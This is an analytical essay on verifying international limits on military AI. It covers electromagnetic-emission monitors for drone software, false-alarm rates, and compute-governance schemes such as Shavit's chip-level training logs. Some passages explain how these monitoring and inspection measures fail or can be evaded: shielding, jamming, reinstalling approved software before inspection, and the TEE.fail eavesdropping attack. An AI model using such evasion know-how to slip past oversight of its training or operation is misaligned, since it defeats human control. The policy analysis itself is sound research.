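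The remaining tool monitors a drone's software without access to the code. Electronic devices give off electromagnetic radiation as they process data, which Mittelsteadt calls Van Eck radiation, after the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck. With the owner's consent, inspectors would attach a sensor to a drone they had just cleared and record a "dictionary" of the patterns its software normally produces. The sensor would then compare new emissions with the dictionary and raise an alarm if it found a pattern that wasn't in it. An alarm would not prove a violation, so inspectors would come back to find out what had changed.

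Mittelsteadt calls the idea "scientifically grounded" because of one DARPA-funded experiment, reported in *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019). At each clock tick, a processor draws a current that depends on the instructions it is executing. This makes the device a weak, accidental radio transmitter, with the clock as its carrier wave and the running program as its signal.

The researchers recorded this signal from a clean device and cut it into overlapping windows of about 5 microseconds to form the dictionary. To check a new recording, their system reconstructed it by replacing each window with the closest dictionary entry. The error at sample n is (x(n) − y(n))², where x(n) is the measured signal and y(n) is the reconstruction. The system averaged this error over 256 samples, so that a brief irregularity would not set it off, and raised an alarm when the average crossed a threshold.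 Lowering the threshold catches more intrusions but also causes more false alarms.

The main test used a simple processor on a programmable chip, running three small programs. The researchers recorded 2,009 runs and attacked 424 of them: 204 with ransomware, 198 with code that floods a network with traffic, and 22 with changes to the program itself. Their system separated the ransomware and flooding attacks from clean runs almost perfectly.

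The 22 code changes, which are closest to what a cheating state would do, were harder to detect. To catch them all, Khan and colleagues had to accept false alarms on up to 1 percent of clean runs in two programs and up to 12 percent in the third. Accuracy remained good with the antenna 1 or 2 meters away and fell slightly at 3 meters.

They also tested a syringe pump, a soldering iron controller and a robotic arm, all running on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist board. For each device, the system detected all 25 infected runs and raised no false alarms in 25 clean ones. But 25 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 11 percent.

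Mittelsteadt writes that the research detected malware "more than 99 percent of the time". The paper's abstract gives a figure above 99.5 percent, but this is the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. According to the abstract, the research also achieved 100 percent detection with less than 1 percent false positives, which fits most of the tests but not the program with 12 percent.

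### From a syringe pump to a drone

A military drone would be much harder to monitor than these devices. When Khan and colleagues moved to a small computer running Linux, the shortest intrusion they could reliably detect grew from about 200 instructions to about 800, because the operating system's activity blurred the signal. They simulated these intrusions by splicing in recordings of another program. The dictionary must also cover nearly everything the software normally does. A program with 20 nested either-or decisions can have more than a million paths, and the researchers say sufficient coverage is difficult for larger programs. They left multi-core processors to future work, but the Orange Pi 5 found in a Russian drone has eight ordinary cores.

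The same group's next system, described in *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019), dealt with some of the practical problems. The researchers trained it on one circuit board and used it to monitor 30 boards of the same design, and it made no errors. Without a correction for slight differences in clock speed, false alarms rose to nearly 100 percent on 13 of the boards. In a 24-hour test, a change in the room's thermostat setting shifted the clock by less than one part in a million, which was enough to ruin detection for hours unless the system corrected for it.

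If a fleet's drones are identical, inspectors might therefore not need a separate dictionary for each one. But drones typically run several programs at once, whereas Sehatbakhsh and colleagues assume that the device runs only one legitimate application and expect that handling several would take significant effort.

Mittelsteadt warns that chips' emissions change as they wear out, and a one-day test can't show how a sensor would cope with years of wear. He also mentions power lines and radar jamming as sources of interference. Khan and colleagues added artificial noise to their recordings and found that moderate noise did little harm. At the highest level they tried, the area under the curve fell to 67 percent, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing. Their system can filter out interference at other frequencies, but a drone in a war may fly through strong jamming. Military electronics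 also often have shielding to keep emissions in, which would prevent the sensor from picking them up.

None of these experiments tested a neural network, which may be harder to monitor. Mittelsteadt worries that a model that alters itself as it learns, or that processes very varied data, could produce unfamiliar emissions without any violation. The hash of a model that keeps learning in the field would also change. A monitor could also miss a violation. A neural network performs much the same sequence of calculations whatever it has learned, so a monitor that recognizes sequences of instructions might be less sensitive to a new model than to a new program.

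Finally, emissions can reveal secrets. Researchers have used them to extract cryptographic keys and even to identify individual instructions. Mittelsteadt argues that the signals from a complex system can show a change but are too garbled to reconstruct its algorithms. A state would probably still insist that the sensor report only whether the signal matches, without releasing the recording. Both sides would then have to trust the sensor, perhaps by designing it together.

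### What an alarm would be worth

Mittelsteadt infers from the experiment that inspectors could detect non-compliant activity "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". This does not follow even if the monitor is right 99 percent of the time, because most drones in a fleet will usually be compliant. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has altered one. A monitor that detects 99 percent of altered drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant ones would almost certainly flag the altered drone, but it would also flag about 10 of the other 999. Only about 1 in 11 alarms would be real.

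The table applies different assumptions to hypothetical fleets. The second row uses the worst false-alarm rate from the main IDEA test, and the third uses the follow-up system's results on 2,000 runs of a robotic arm.

| Altered drones out of 1,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Expected alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | about 11 | about 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 12% | about 121 | under 1% |
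| 1 | 98.2% | 0.2% | about 3 | about 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | about 108 | about 92% |

These figures are for a single round of checks. If the monitor ran them every day, inspectors might face ten false alarms a day, and a cheating state could blame a real alarm on faulty equipment.

The last row is more favorable to Mittelsteadt, since a single altered drone hardly matters under Nitze's standard. If a state altered 100 drones, the number of alarms would jump from about 10 to over 100, and inspectors would know something was wrong before opening any drones. Monitoring is therefore more useful for noticing that a fleet has changed than for proving that the owner of a particular drone broke the agreement. Even then, a routine update to the whole fleet could produce the same jump.

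### An update on the eve of war

Lamberth and Scharre describe a more dangerous version of this problem. If a state updates its drones just before a conflict, only to make them work better, the monitors will correctly report a change, and other states may assume that the state has broken the agreement. Continuous monitoring could then make a crisis worse even without false alarms. Mittelsteadt's remedy is to re-inspect, but a state that expects war within days is unlikely to let foreign inspectors take its drones apart.

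One option is to monitor only the open zones, so that improved navigation software would not trigger an alert. This is easy with hashes, because inspectors can choose which files to include, but harder with a Van Eck sensor unless the open zone has its own processor. Inspectors could also approve updates in advance by reading the new version in peacetime and recording its hash. The state could then install it at any time. This would work for planned improvements, but not for urgent repairs during a war.

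As an alternative to continuous monitoring, Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting compliant code that nobody should alter into physical hardware, such as read-only memory or a purpose-built chip. They cite Mittelsteadt for this idea, but the cited pages do not propose it. To cheat, a state would then have to open each drone and replace a part, which for a large fleet takes far longer than sending out an update and gives others more time to notice. But the state also couldn't quickly fix a dangerous bug in that code, so the best candidate is a short, simple program that should rarely need to change, such as the checkpoint in front of the weapons.

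## How later work used the report, and the turn from weapons to data centers

Later researchers have occasionally cited Mittelsteadt but have made little use of his main idea. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites him in two endnotes. One lists him among three sources for the hope that inspectors might check how software behaves without seeing private information. His report supports this only loosely, because its inspectors do read the code in the open zones. The other endnote concerns software changes after an inspection. Both notes reappear in Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 journal article, which reworks much of the CNAS paper. Neither work mentions verification zones or checkpoints when discussing inspections.

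*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites Mittelsteadt once, in a list of works on whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable. In the same sentence, Shavit credits Scharre and Lamberth with highlighting the importance of verification, although that was Mittelsteadt's whole subject. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites Scharre and Lamberth's CNAS paper but not Mittelsteadt. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) does not cite him either.

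Mittelsteadt thanks the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who later commented on Shavit's paper and co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). This connection does not show that the earlier work influenced the later work.

### Four ways to check military AI

Lamberth and Scharre describe four ways to verify limits on military AI. One is intrusive inspection, Mittelsteadt's approach. They consider it "a weak option" unless states can deal with quick software updates.

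Another approach is to regulate physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If states feared swarms of small antipersonnel drones, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missile, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Inspectors could enforce such a drone ban mostly by measuring the drones. But armies would also lose small armed drones flown by people, which the war in Ukraine has made hard to give up.

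States could also regulate what an AI system visibly does. For example, they could agree on how autonomous naval vessels must behave near other ships, whatever algorithm each navy uses. This approach fails where outsiders can't see the behavior, as with AI in nuclear command. A software update can also change a system's behavior quickly. Observing an attack wouldn't show whether a person or a program ordered it, since the two may look the same from outside.

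The remaining option is to restrict computing power. In their 2022 CNAS paper, Lamberth and Scharre were cautious about this because it was unclear how long AI laboratories could keep increasing the amount they used. By spring 2023, the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and OpenAI had released GPT-4. Lamberth and Scharre now wrote that restricting access to large-scale computing could be "a particularly effective approach" to denying others the most advanced AI. They argued that restrictions might work even if some chips got through, because a violator needs a great many. They had also begun to worry that general-purpose models could help people launch cyber, chemical or biological attacks, which inspecting drones would not prevent.

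### From one drone to thousands of chips

This approach, which researchers call compute governance, regulates AI through the chips and data centers used to build and run it. Inspectors check what thousands of chips are computing rather than what the AI in a drone can command, and they may be inspecting a company instead of an army. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits, software records, hardware and protections for whistleblowers as ways to verify "AI developers and operators".

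The table compares Mittelsteadt's proposals with Shavit's design for data centers.

| | Weapon (Mittelsteadt) | Data center (Shavit) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Subsystems of a drone | Large numbers of AI chips |
| Claim checked | No AI can command a critical function | No large training run broke the rules |
| Record kept | Hash of the inspected code | Hashes of parts of the model, taken during training |
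| Sensor | Van Eck monitor attached to the drone | Built-in software on each chip |
| Secret protected | Most of the weapon's software | The model, its training data and its settings |

Shavit's design could help check an agreement between two states not to train models above a certain size without permission. Each chip's built-in software interrupts its work at random moments and copies the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it. The owner stores the copy, and the inspectors later get a hash of it. Because the timing is random, the owner can't put a harmless model in the memory just before a copy is made.

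The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating the run would take as much computation as the original, so the two sides would instead look for less demanding tests of whether the transcript is genuine. They could carry out these tests in a neutral data center so the owner wouldn't have to reveal the model. Inspectors can tell from a genuine transcript whether the run broke the rules.

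Inspectors also have to know which chips exist. Shavit would track them from the few factories that make them, then physically check a random sample. The number of chips to check, n, follows from a short formula:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here p is the desired chance of catching an illegal run, and q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip contains evidence of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and keeps 4 percent of them on an illegal run for 30 days after the run passes the size limit. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will save at least one in that time. That makes q about 3.8 percent, so checking 60 randomly chosen chips gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

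The sample can be this small because a big violation needs many chips and one snapshot is enough to expose it. Smaller violations require many more checks. Shavit calculates that if there were 10 million chips in the world, catching every training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 2.4 million checks a year, compared with 58 for a run about 40,000 times larger.

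Sampling could help with weapons as well. If a state had altered a tenth of its drones, opening 22 at random would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone, provided they could recognize it. But the state could reinstall the approved software before they arrived. Past violations would be harder to hide on a chip, because its log records what it did earlier.

In this respect Shavit's design is closer to the "glass boxes" of Gubrud and Altmann than to anything in Mittelsteadt. In both designs, the owner has to produce a secret record that matches a stored fingerprint. Shavit does not cite Gubrud or Altmann, so he probably reached the idea independently.

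Shavit's design has gaps. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training a neural network. Some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would not cover them. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. He also accepts that a state with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 makes that safeguard less reliable, because the researchers eavesdropped on the connection between processor and memory without needing to damage the processor.

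### What inspectors could do soon

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, future chips might report their own location, but inspectors could already visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

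Two of their ideas resemble parts of Mittelsteadt's scheme. Under "compute accounting", a data center declares what its chips have been used for, and inspectors check the declarations. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run. Inspectors assume the worst about whatever stays hidden, as they do with Mittelsteadt's quarantine zones.

The other idea is for inspectors to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code, but they would have to watch the cables.

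In November 2024 they also estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. Researchers have since proposed combining such devices with security features inside the chips and with human sources, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several independent checks. Much of this hardware has not yet been built or tested against determined attackers.

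Wasil and colleagues list some methods that require no access: satellite images, electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Infrared cameras may detect a large data center's heat from above, though a state could build the center underground or pump the heat into a lake. Customs data are less useful against a country that makes its own chips. Still, a secret data center leaves traces that new software on an old drone does not.

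Baker draws "qualified optimism" from nuclear arms control. He looks at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on US and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system in each category had no known major failures, but some weaker, earlier systems did. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb. States then strengthened the inspections. Baker concludes that states should start with an incomplete system for AI that they can expand quickly, and develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

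He finds no obvious nuclear precedent for verifying software or AI hardware. He is optimistic only about verifying AI development that needs very many specialized chips. Few companies can make these chips, whereas the small computers found in Russian drones are ordinary commercial products that nobody could realistically track.

### The drone's software is still unchecked

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Lamberth and Scharre therefore see training as the best point of control. Once a model exists, people can copy, leak or steal it. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 appeared after 14 months, and that Meta's LLaMA leaked online despite the company's attempts to limit access.

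Shavit acknowledges that his system does not cover small-scale training, which people can often do on a few consumer graphics processors. He gives the example of computer vision for terrorists' drones. The system also could not detect copies of a model that someone had already trained illegally.

This is a serious gap for a treaty on human control of weapons. An inspector with a perfect record of every large training run in Russia would still not know what the small computer in a Geran-4 is allowed to do. Even if the drone's model had been trained in a monitored data center, the record would not show whether someone had connected the model to the trigger.

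Data-center checks could help answer some military questions that Mittelsteadt left aside. Baker's example is a rule requiring that large models used in autonomous weapons be trained to reduce unintended behavior. A training transcript could show whether a developer had done this, which is useful because even a human-controlled drone can carry unreliable software. The rule would do little for weapons that use small models.

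The methods would be hard to apply to the narrower version of the Trump–Xi understanding, which concerns major military operations. A headquarters could run large models in a data center, but checking how a model was trained would not reveal whether a general or the model had made the decision. Inspectors would need to monitor the model in use, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. It seems very unlikely that either country would allow such monitoring in a command center.

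### Would states want the limits?

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past agreements that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, but many militaries see AI as "game-changing". A total ban on military AI isn't feasible, because AI has many harmless military uses and no agreed definition.

That leaves partial rules, which have a worse record in wartime than complete bans. Early attempts to restrict submarines and aerial bombing, for example, broke down. Mittelsteadt's standard case is a partial rule: AI may fly a drone but not fire its weapons. "No machine may order an attack" sounds almost as clear as "no gas", but it is less clear when applied to a drone like the Geran-4, which divides the attack between a person and a computer.

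Mistakes can also destroy an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by accident, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A false alarm from a monitoring device could lead to the same retaliation without any violation, so a verification system with many false alarms may be worse than having no system.

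The article in War on the Rocks objects more generally that solving one problem of verifying AI can worsen another. If inspectors use AI to analyze what they collect, they will detect more violations but also infer more secrets unrelated to the treaty. If the inspected state limits their access in response, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

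The cycle can be avoided. Baker describes how inspectors under New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, could count the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid their design. The cover worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors did not need to know anything else about them. Mittelsteadt's closed zones follow the same principle, but it is harder to tell where a command came from than to count covered warheads.

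War on the Rocks also discusses less ambitious agreements, which would provide only warning of new capabilities so that both sides could keep developing AI with less risk of surprise. It considers these most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Emission monitoring would suit such an agreement better than it would suit a ban, because a change in a fleet would be worth knowing about even if it broke no rule.
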